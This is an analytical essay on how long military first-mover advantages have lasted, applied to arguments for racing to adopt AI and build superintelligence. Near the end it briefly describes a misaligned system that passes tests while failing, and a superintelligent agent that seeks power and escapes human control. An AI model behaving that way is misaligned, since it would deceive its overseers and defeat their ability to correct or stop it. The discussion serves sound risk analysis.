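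| Technology | First to field it | Leader, and when its lead began | What ended the lead | Window | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships | Britain, December 1906 | Britain, December 1906 | Germany's first, October 1909 | 34 months | Britain kept the larger fleet |
| Tanks, First World War | Britain, September 1916 | Britain, November 1917 | armistice, November 1918 | 12 months | Allied victory, with tanks as an auxiliary |
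| Panzer divisions against France | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, September 1939 | France's defeat, June 1940 | 9 months | Germany occupied much of France |
| Panzer divisions against Britain | Britain, September 1916 | Germany, September 1939 | El Alamein, October 1942 | 37 months | Germany lost the war |
| Large carriers as one force | Britain, September 1918 | Japan, December 1941 | Midway, June 1942 | 6 months | Japan lost the war |
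| Multi-carrier groups | Britain, September 1918 | United States, February 1944 | Japan's surrender, August 1945 | 18 months | the United States won the war |
| Radar, North Sea coast | Britain, September 1938 | Germany, December 1939 | night bombing, April 1940 | 4 months | British bombers flew mainly at night |
| Radar, fighter control | Britain, September 1938 | Britain, July 1940 | night bombing, September 1940 | 2 months | Germany did not invade |
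| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | United States, August 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 48 months | Japan surrendered; Moscow kept Eastern Europe |
| Guided weapons against regular armies | United States, 1968 | United States, January 1991 | Russian cruise missiles, October 2015 | nearly 25 years | Iraq's army lost in six weeks |
| Guided weapons in Iraq | United States, 1968 | United States, January 1991 | insurgency, mid-2003 | about 12 years | years of fighting in cities |
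| Excalibur shells | United States, 2007 | Ukraine, by January 2023 | jamming, August 2023 | at least 7 months | gunners relied more on drones |
| FPV drones | Ukraine, 2022 | Ukraine, 2022 | Russian copies, autumn 2023 | 9 to 21 months | the front barely moved |
| Fibre-guided drones | Russia, spring 2024 | Russia, August 2024 | Ukrainian copies, 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Russia retook its Kursk region |
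| AI for targeting | United States, by 2024 | United States, February 2026 | nothing known by December 2026 | 9 months so far | heavy bombing of Iran, no strategic success |

Rivals closed eleven of these fifteen windows, six by copying and five by countering. Four of the five countermeasures worked within seven months. Copies usually took longer: 6 to 21 months for the two kinds of drone, and 34 months to almost 25 years for the rest. An article in Military Strategy Magazine likewise argues that opponents usually find an answer before long to "silver bullets", new weapons that bring a sudden advantage in battle. The answer often needs no new weapon. For example, both air forces got round daylight radar by flying at night.

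### Counting the first to field

Six of the technologies have enough history to judge who gained most: tanks, carriers, radar, the atomic bomb, guided weapons and FPV drones. In four of them, the first country to field the technology also gained most, on balance: Britain with radar, the United States with the bomb and guided weapons, and Ukraine with FPV drones. Britain also fielded tanks and carriers first, but on balance did not gain most from either.

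The score of four out of six depends on a few debatable choices:

- Germany sank a battleship with a radio-guided bomb in 1943. Starting the history of guided weapons there lowers the score to three.
- Russia copied FPV drones and neither side has won with them. Calling that case undecided as well lowers it to two.
- Stopping the story of the tank in 1918 makes Britain the main beneficiary, which raises the original score to five.
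- Germany was also first with jet fighters and ballistic missiles, which did little for it. Adding them gives four out of eight.

Luck could easily produce the same score. If a coin toss decided which of two rivals gained most, the side that fielded first would still come out ahead in at least four of six cases 34 per cent of the time (22 in 64). The United States was also by far the richest country when it fielded the atomic bomb and the laser-guided bomb, so its wealth may explain both the early start and the benefit.

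The claim that speed decides wars is no stronger if we count the first country to use a technology well instead of the first to field it. Germany was the first to use panzer divisions well, and Japan the first to use massed carriers well, and both won spectacular victories before losing the war.

### Krepinevich and Overy

The best-known case for the value of being first is Andrew Krepinevich's *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest in 1994. It counts as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. Krepinevich argues that a revolution needs new technology, weapons built around it, a new way of fighting and a new organisation. Together these often make a force at least ten times as effective, but none is enough alone.

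The 2023 book *The Origins of Victory* argues that the military that first masters a new form of warfare "enjoys a clear and potentially decisive advantage over its rivals", in a passage quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *In a War Against China, America Could Be the Underdog*. Hundley takes a similar view in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Pentagon. He expects technology-driven revolutions to keep favouring the first nation "to develop and use them".

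Neither writer is talking about which country buys something first. Krepinevich's successful innovators had a clear idea of the military problem they wanted to solve, and their leaders stayed in their jobs for an unusually long time. Todd (2024), in *Guest Book Review*, gives two of the book's examples. William Moffett ran the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics for twelve years, and General Bill Creech led the US Air Force's Tactical Air Command for six. A country could adopt every new device immediately and still fail by this standard.

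Overy replies, in his review of the book, that such leads do not last. Germany's lead in combining tanks and aircraft was very short, and by the end of the war the Allies fought in the same way with far more of both. He makes the same argument about the present. America had a large lead in precision warfare, but China and Russia began catching up almost at once, and he judges what remains of the lead to be slender at best.

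The two men disagree less than this suggests. Krepinevich had already written in 1994 that since Napoleon's time no country had kept a monopoly for long. France pioneered steam warships in the 1840s and began the first seagoing ironclad fleet in the late 1850s, and Britain quickly overtook it in both. But he also thought that such monopolies, though fleeting, were "real and often decisive in war", and his main example was France in 1940. So the dispute is about whether a short lead is enough. That depends on how quickly the leader can finish the war:

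a lead decides a war if the time needed to defeat the rival < the window

Germany defeated France in six weeks, well within its nine-month window. The coalition took about as long to defeat Iraq. Japan's carriers were the best in the world for six months, but Japan could not reach American shipyards. Germany's window against Britain was four times as long as the one against France, but Germany still could not get its tanks across the Channel. Overy is right about most of the cases in the table, while Krepinevich is right about the rare ones in which a weaker opponent could not survive the first campaign.

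Another difficulty with Krepinevich's thesis is that mastery is easiest to recognise after a victory. In 1994 he compared the Gulf War to the battle of Cambrai, as a glimpse of a revolution still in its early stages. His later book treats the same war as the outstanding demonstration of the precision revolution. If an expert could not tell how far the revolution had advanced three years after the war ended, governments will struggle to know which form of warfare to master first.

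### HMS Dreadnought

Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906 is the closest of the cases to a planned first move. Battleships of the time carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones, which made their fire hard to direct, and their engines could not run at full speed for long. By the early 1900s the Admiralty knew that the American, Italian and Japanese navies were considering a ship with only big guns. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, decided to build one before they did, according to 1914-1918-online's *Dreadnought, HMS* (2016).

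HMS Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, twice as many as its contemporaries. Turbine engines gave it a steady 21 knots when most battleships managed 15 to 18. Portsmouth dockyard laid it down on 2 October 1905, and the navy commissioned it 14 months later, on 2 December 1906. The builders saved time partly by using guns and turrets made for other ships. The first comparable American ships took more than three years.

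Germany's Navy Bill of 1906 provided for three large ships of the new kind a year, and in 1908 Germany raised the rate to four. The first of these ships, SMS Nassau, entered service on 1 October 1909. There was no war, so the date Dreadnought joined the fleet has to stand in for effective use, which gives Britain a window of 34 months.

Fisher's critics said that he had thrown away Britain's large advantage in older battleships and let Germany start the race on level terms. Horowitz partly agrees. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, he argues that the change to dreadnoughts helped Germany gain on Britain after a period of inferiority, because newer naval powers had no large, obsolete fleet to convert or abandon. But if the United States or Japan had built the first dreadnought, Britain's older battleships would still have lost their value and Britain would have been behind, so on that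 reasoning Fisher was sensible to hurry.

Adopting the dreadnought first did not give Britain a lasting edge. Its lead after 1909 came from building more ships, which the government paid for partly with new taxes. When war broke out, Britain had 29 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. Counting ships still under construction, the figures were 45 and 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Both ratios are about 1.7 to one.

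Fisher also described the opposite strategy, which was to put off building until the last possible hour, see what the rival had started, and then "plunge with a design 50 percent better" (quoted in Todd). Germany laid down Nassau in July 1907. If Britain had begun its own ship then and built it in fourteen months, it would have been ready in September 1908, more than a year before Nassau. But the next British dreadnoughts took over two years each, and at that pace the two ships would have been finished at about the same time. Waiting works only for a country that can build faster than its rivals and has the guns ready.

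Fisher may not have wanted a battleship race at all. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, describes the ship as a "technology demonstrator" for a new strategy based on submarines and fast armoured cruisers, which Fisher expected to make the battle line obsolete. If Ross is right, building Dreadnought first led the navy towards the kind of fleet Fisher was trying to leave behind.

### Cost and reorganisation

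Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which helped to explain the short atomic monopoly and the slow spread of carrier warfare, predicts the length of a lead from two things. One is how much the innovation costs, including whether civilians also have a use for it. The other is how much an armed force must reorganise in order to use it. High costs favour countries that are already powerful. Heavy reorganisation gives the first user a longer lead, because rivals can buy the equipment and still fail to use it. Yale Review of International Studies sets out how he rated his four main cases:

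| Innovation | Cost | Reorganisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | high | high | few countries ever matched American carrier warfare |
| Atomic bomb | high | low | the Soviet Union caught up in 48 months |
| Battleships, 1906 | medium | medium | Germany answered in 34 months |
| Suicide bombing | low | high | al-Qaeda adopted it; the Provisional IRA did not |

The last row is included because money cannot explain which groups adopted suicide bombing. Older, previously successful groups such as the IRA had the means to adopt it, but they had settled habits and many people who could block a change.

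Horowitz judges whether a force can reorganise by how broadly it defines its job, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has been since the state lost a major war or changed its regime. The last measure fits the German army, which formed the first panzer divisions after Germany's defeat and change of regime in 1918, while the victorious French army was slower. It fits the US Navy badly, since the navy learned to use carriers without a defeat.

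The reviewer in Yale Review of International Studies objects that organisational capacity is so hard to measure that the argument risks being circular, explaining adoption by capacity and then inferring capacity from adoption. An old organisation might also have lasted because it adapts well. The reviewer also estimates that modern submarines and fighter jets make similar, moderate demands, yet far more countries operate jets.

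The table of windows shows another gap in the theory. Fighter Command's system was hard to copy because it needed trained operators, filter rooms, telephone lines and years of exercises. The theory therefore predicts a long lead, but Britain's window lasted two months because the Luftwaffe did not need to copy the system to get round it. Horowitz recognises that states may counter an innovation instead of adopting it, as many did with submarines and missiles against carriers. But the cost and reorganisation a technology requires measure how hard it is to adopt, which has little to do with how hard it is to get round.

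### Electricity and submarines

These arguments all treat a technology as a weapon or a way of fighting. In *Engines of power*, the political scientists Ding and Dafoe consider general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into many uses and need changes in other technologies before their benefits appear. Their example is electricity. They expect such a technology to affect armed forces over decades, in many small ways at once, and partly by making the whole economy more productive. They also expect it to favour forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry.

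Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, telephones, radio and firing guns, not for the battlefield shocks and destructive rays that magazines of the 1880s and 1890s predicted. Radio took decades to spread. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, but Germany finished equipping its air force with radio only in 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

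Ding and Dafoe test the importance of civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. Russia's armed forces funded electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised manufacturers. In 1904 they jammed Japanese radio signals, the first use of electronic warfare in battle. Russian electric mines were so good that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, imported its high-voltage transformers, and did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity per head until 1930. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans learned its marching orders from its radio messages, and the battle cost Russia some 100,000 prisoners.

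Russia was poorer than Britain, and its generals may have been worse at adopting anything new. Ding and Dafoe therefore look at submarines, which appeared in the same years as military uses of electricity but had almost no civilian use. If poverty or conservatism explained Russia's lag in electricity, it should have lagged just as badly in submarines. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the world's first submarine minelayer in 1912. In the Baltic, Russian submarines of one class sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, compared with fifteen sunk by British submarines there during the whole war. The gap was narrower than in electricity, which suggests that a state can become competent in one weapon by spending on it, but not in a technology used throughout its military and economy.

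This comparison is clever but thin. Britain had sent only a small flotilla to the Baltic, so the count of eight sinkings against fifteen makes the Russians look better than they were. Submarines also ran on electric motors, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that Russia depended on Germany for submarine engines, which left it short when war came. They present electricity as a single case to build on. Britain's air defence in 1940 offers some support from outside their study, because the radar stations were of little use without the telephone network, and the engineers who connected them worked for the civilian Post Office.

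Their theory challenges the common view, which Horowitz partly shares, that technologies driven by civilian companies spread quickly and so narrow the gaps between armed forces. A state can get a dynamo quickly, but electrifying an army takes a generation and thousands of electricians. Before 1914, the US Army struggled to keep its electricians because an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with the same skills earned about $100.

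Ding and Dafoe also apply the timetable to AI. If AI follows electricity, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That date looks late because the United States has already used AI to help choose thousands of targets, and Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have their effects sooner. But the theory concerns spread across a whole force, not heavy use of one targeting system.

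### Why some leads lasted

High cost preserved the leader's advantage only when no rival would or could pay. The atomic bomb was extremely expensive, yet the Soviet Union built its own within four years because Stalin gave it priority. America's lead in guided weapons lasted six times as long, largely because the Soviet Union had collapsed and China was still poor.

Secrecy did little to protect devices such as the plutonium bomb and centimetre-wave radar. Methods were harder to steal. Göring knew about the radar masts along the English coast but not how much the fighters depended on them. An enemy can pick up a device from a crash site but has to retrain thousands of people to adopt a method.

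That is also why leads in organisation tended to last longer than leads in technology. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the nineteenth century. Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together, and its rivals then had to reorganise. No country could keep a lead in railways themselves, because merchants everywhere wanted fast freight and paid for the tracks.

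Cheap commercial parts also kept leads in drones short. Russia and Ukraine could both buy them, so each copied the other in less than two years. Leads were shortest where the enemy could respond by changing its habits or switching on a jammer. In those cases, a force stayed ahead only if it had the next version nearly ready, as the British did with their second anti-submarine radar.

### When being late was ruinous

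France is the clearest case of a country that lost a war because it was late. It had bought its tanks in time but was late in organising them. Krepinevich exaggerates when he writes that both sides had radios, since most French tanks had none, but he is right that the main difference was organisation. Germany attacked before France had caught up, and France had nowhere to retreat to while it learned.

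The Soviet Union was at least as badly prepared in 1941. It survived, with enormous losses, because it had space, reserves and factories beyond the Germans' reach. Russia had also fought on for three years after its defeat at Tannenberg. The Channel protected Britain from a similar invasion.

In other cases, adopting late did less harm. No enemy tested the American carriers until 1941, the United States never used its atomic monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and Ukraine's other drones kept working while it copied Russia's fibre-guided ones.

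Iraq's defeat in 1991 looks like France's, but adopting new technology faster would not have prevented it. Iraq could not have built stealth aircraft or a satellite network, however early it started. Training its tank crews better would have cost little and, according to Biddle's simulations, would have made American losses much higher.

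## What the record says about arguments for racing on AI

The Gulf War is also the main historical example in a different argument for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States and its allies to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. He writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Hegseth's argument is about how fast the armed forces adopt AI that already exists. A reader could accept either argument and reject the other, and past weapons are a much better test of Hegseth's.

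### The premises

| Argument | Premise | Can past weapons test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt existing AI fastest | AI makes a force that uses it well much more effective | no; the evidence comes from Ukraine and Iran |
| | The force that fields AI first will be the first to use it well | yes |
| | Its lead will last long enough to matter in a war | yes |
| | Faulty systems will do less harm than delay | partly, if AI fails in the ways other weapons do |
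| Build superintelligence first | People can build superintelligence and keep control of it | no |
| | Once AI does the research, a lead of months becomes enormous | no |
| | Superintelligence would produce decades' worth of new weapons in a few years | partly, as to how fast factories and armies can absorb them |
| | Such a lead would defeat any rival, even a nuclear power | partly; nobody has ever disarmed a nuclear power by force |
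| | Rivals could not copy, steal or sabotage the work in time | yes |

Aschenbrenner adds a political premise, that an authoritarian government would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

Hegseth's premise that the first to field a technology will be the first to use it well was wrong for tanks and carriers. It fits Ukraine's cheap drones better, but he applies it to everything from office software to targeting.

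### Adopting quickly and carefully

A good historical argument for fast adoption comes from the wider economy. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, notes that output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by 7 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. These gains took decades and came from civilian industry, as Ding and Dafoe would expect, so they are a poor reason to rush a particular weapon.

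Scharre denies that there is an AI arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast, and in 2020 AI research took about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is now old, but his main worry does not depend on it. He fears that governments will cut testing to get ahead if they believe they are in a race. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people.

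The Osprey's deadline came from its funding, not from a rival, so the case shows only that deadlines reduce testing. The Panther is a better example of what Scharre fears, because Germany put the production date ahead of quality to match the T-34. Scharre notes that a programme can be both slow and careless. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment. Hegseth might therefore remove much of the testing without gaining much speed. Scharre also advises governments not to talk of an AI arms race, because such talk encourages rivals to take shortcuts too.

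*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the tank to argue that a country that makes a breakthrough can still lose its lead if it fails to integrate the new technology. Britain introduced the tank, but Germany's "systematic adoption" soon left the British behind. The paper recommends "rapid and prudent" adoption of AI. The example is good evidence for prudence but weaker evidence for speed, since Germany formed its first panzer divisions 19 years after the British attack at Flers.

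They take prudence to mean keeping people in charge of the gravest decisions. They expect approval of individual strikes to become a reflexive "accept, accept, accept", and think it matters more that a human explicitly approves severe or escalatory attacks. Otherwise, they warn, a small AI mistake could set off reprisals before anyone could step in, much as automated trading made share prices plunge within minutes in 2010. But a strike on one building looks minor to the officer approving it, and it can still kill many civilians if the building is mislabeled.

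### The Gulf War as a model

Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead over Iraq at 20 to 30 years. It lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a short lead would be worth a long one:

lead in weapons = lead in calendar time × speed-up in research

If research ran ten times as fast as normal, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20-to-30-year lead of 1991, and a lead of four months would equal a little over three years.

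The comparison leaves out several things, including the Iraqi mistakes that Biddle stresses. Weapons also have to be built and delivered to units after the research is done. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even if superintelligence supplied a complete design for a missile defence, how fast a country could build it might still depend on its existing industry. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories would multiply quickly. But somebody has to build the first ones, and he himself says that China has added roughly as much electricity capacity in the past decade as the United States has in total.

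Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and swarms of tiny drones to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. Such an attack would have to work almost perfectly, because a rival that lost 99 per cent of its 500 warheads would still have five, enough to destroy several cities. No case in the record closely resembles such an attack, though the United States could not dictate terms to Stalin even when it alone had the bomb.

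His claim that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive is harder to dismiss, because it relies partly on hacking good enough to shut down an enemy's armed forces, and hacking needs no new factories. The question then is whether anyone can keep a lead in AI for even that long.

### How long AI leads last now

The best public evidence compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On an index of ability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an earlier estimate and a separate one for cyber abilities, which the British government's AI Security Institute has tested as well. The largest estimated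 gap is for the most dangerous cyber abilities and comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

| Source of estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability, open-weight against closed | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | the same | 4 months |
| AISI, on a model of June 2026 | cyber ability, open-weight against closed | 4 to 7 months |
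| Epoch AI, October 2026 | the same | 6 to 7 months |
| Amodei, May 2026 | most dangerous cyber abilities, China against the United States | 6 to 12 months |

AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months, so by its tests the followers were gaining. Ten weeks after Amodei spoke, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important tests. But Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could slip to as much as nine months behind because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on copying.

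Copying here mostly means distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Learning from a model that already reasons well is much cheaper than working out how to make one do so. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, credits distillation with shortening the expensive last stretch of building a near-leading model, but not with all of China's progress. It notes that Chinese companies also have excellent researchers and a great deal of computing power. They still have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By August 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged the latest Chinese models capable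 of many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth.

The four-month gap is shorter than the time it took to copy any weapon in the historical cases. The fastest copy, Ukraine's fibre-guided drones, took 6 to 12 months. But Epoch AI measures when a model becomes available, while the historical times run until a copied weapon got results, and a Chinese army unit might need years to use a model well. The gap also leaves out models that companies have not released.

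On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A secret way into an enemy's communications would give a state something close to the hacking advantage Aschenbrenner has in mind. Two companies reached something of the kind at about the same time, which suggests that any lead one of the best developers has over another is very short.

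This falls short of proof. The companies do not say that they found the same weaknesses, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that they will not publish exact dates. Both companies are American and draw on the same pool of researchers, so their near-tie is weak evidence about China. Defenders also have a countermeasure in newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies have moved up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

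A follower can also do harm while trailing the leader. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. In this case the danger comes from the defender's delay, and the remedy is to send out fixes faster.

### If AI does the research

AI may design its own successors, which no past weapon did. Models already write much of the software that AI companies use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow.

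Whether the gap grows depends on how we measure it. Suppose that AI ability, on some scale, doubles every 12 months and a rival is six months behind. The leader is then 1.4 times as capable. Now suppose that automated research cuts the doubling time to two months and the rival follows the same path half a year later:

leader's advantage = 2^(months of lead ÷ months to double)

If ability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader 2^(6 ÷ 12), or 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If automation cuts the doubling time to two months, the same lead makes it 2^(6 ÷ 2), or 8, times as capable. This larger gap is the best reason to think that the historical windows underestimate the value of a lead in AI. To lengthen the lead in months as well, the leader would have to turn its ability into more chips than the rival can get, or stop the rival from working.

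The same arithmetic also makes theft more valuable. Aschenbrenner himself says that China could steal the crucial methods, or the finished model, from American companies with poor security. A stolen copy would erase a six-month lead overnight, whereas Soviet physicists with stolen bomb plans still needed years to build the factories. If he is right about the value of a lead, securing the models may protect it more than hurrying would.

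### A model of cutting corners

Three researchers worked out in 2013 how a race could affect safety. The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, has several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so

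score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works well with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the teams settle at the safety level

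s = μ ÷ (e × number of teams)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and with μ and e both equal to 1, s is 1 ÷ 2, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The next table shows how two teams that both want safety get there. With enmity at 1, the value to a team is its chance of winning times its safety level.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Value to A |
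|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 per cent | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 59.5 per cent | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 per cent | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 59.5 per cent | 0.24 |

If both start fully safe, A gains by cutting its precautions a little. B does the same, and they continue until both reach 0.5, where a further cut no longer helps either side. Each then has the same chance of winning as at the start, but half the value.

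Five such teams would settle at a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity between two teams would bring them back to complete safety. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, or everyone's, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team has more reason to take risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close.

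One result supports Aschenbrenner's argument. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a team far ahead can be careful. He likewise says that a leader might have to pause for six months to make superintelligence safe, and that a two-month lead would be too short for this. But six months is longer than the average gap Epoch AI measures today, and about as long as the gap it measures in cyber ability.

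The 50 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differences in hostility between teams, vague information and the step-by-step course of a real race. Teams in the model cannot invest in capability or steal it, and a rival cannot catch up after the winner has finished. The model therefore fits a race for superintelligence better than the adoption of a targeting aid, where coming second matters much less. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which the GBU-28 and the M16 give reason to doubt.

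### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that they lead somewhere else. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), they take it that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about survival. They then see three dangers:

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the work is finished. If its spies can steal the work instead, the race gains the leader nothing.
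- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat every army would be the worst possible one to lose control of. To be decisive it would also have to improve very suddenly, or rivals would keep up, and that would leave the least time to learn to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country as well as its enemies, which undermines the aim of protecting democracy.

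The record supports Hendrycks and colleagues on spying, since Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb. It gives less support to their fear of attack. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to stop its atomic programme, and they mention that Washington seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s, but it held back. They still build a strategy on the threat of sabotage, arguing that no great power would dare try for a monopoly if its rivals could wreck its project with cyberattacks or bombs. This might hold, but only if each government spots dangerous projects in time and none mistakes ordinary work for one.

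Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, and racing is the best reply to a rival that races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a country does better to hold back when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

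which is true whenever p is above 11 per cent. That makes co-operation look easy, but it depends heavily on the 2. If a government thought that winning alone was worth 9, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival. If it thought that winning was worth more than 10, it would race whatever the rival did. Aschenbrenner and his critics therefore differ mostly over how likely the winner is to keep control, and so how much winning is worth.

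Distrust can produce a race even between governments that see the danger. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement that each side can verify. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, but this looks doubtful because companies now develop the most capable models for sale.

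Aschenbrenner calls hopes for such a treaty fanciful. He wants the democracies to win a clear lead and then offer others safety rules and a share of the benefits, which he says is how the United States handled nuclear weapons. But the United States reached no such agreement while it alone had the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 19 years after the Soviet Union got the bomb, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate it.

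### Faults in every copy

Weapons rushed into service in the past are an imperfect guide to how AI might fail, because rifles jam independently, while copies of one AI model can all fail at once. If each of 1,000 rifles has a 1 per cent chance of jamming at a given moment, about ten will jam, and the soldiers beside those ten can go on firing. If 1,000 drones run identical copies of an AI model that is fooled by 1 per cent of situations, every drone works in 99 situations out of 100, and all 1,000 fail in the other one. The average number of failures is the same, but when the drones fail, none are left working. An enemy who discovers a situation that fools the model can also create it on purpose.

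Real drones would see slightly different things, and an army could use several different models, so the failures would be less uniform than this. A corrected model can also replace every faulty copy within days, whereas the US Army had to modify its M16s one by one. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and a rule that brings in a new model every month gives people less time to learn each one's weaknesses.

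A soldier knows at once when a rifle jams, but a misaligned system keeps working and may do well in tests, because the tests reward what it was trained to do. With today's targeting software, people could still find the fault and switch the system off. Katzke and Futerman warn that people might not be able to do this with a superintelligent system, since a capable agent could seek power as a means to almost any goal. When the Panther failed at Kursk, Germany lost some tanks but not its whole army, so it could repair the Panther afterward. Nobody can count on a similar chance to fix a system strong enough to defeat every army in the world.

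The Manhattan Project came closest to facing a risk of this kind, when its scientists checked whether a bomb might set the atmosphere alight. Arthur Compton later recalled his view: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis than to run the chance". The scientists had a well-defined physics question that they could answer by calculation with hardly any delay to the work. AI researchers have no such calculation for whether a superintelligent system would stay under control.
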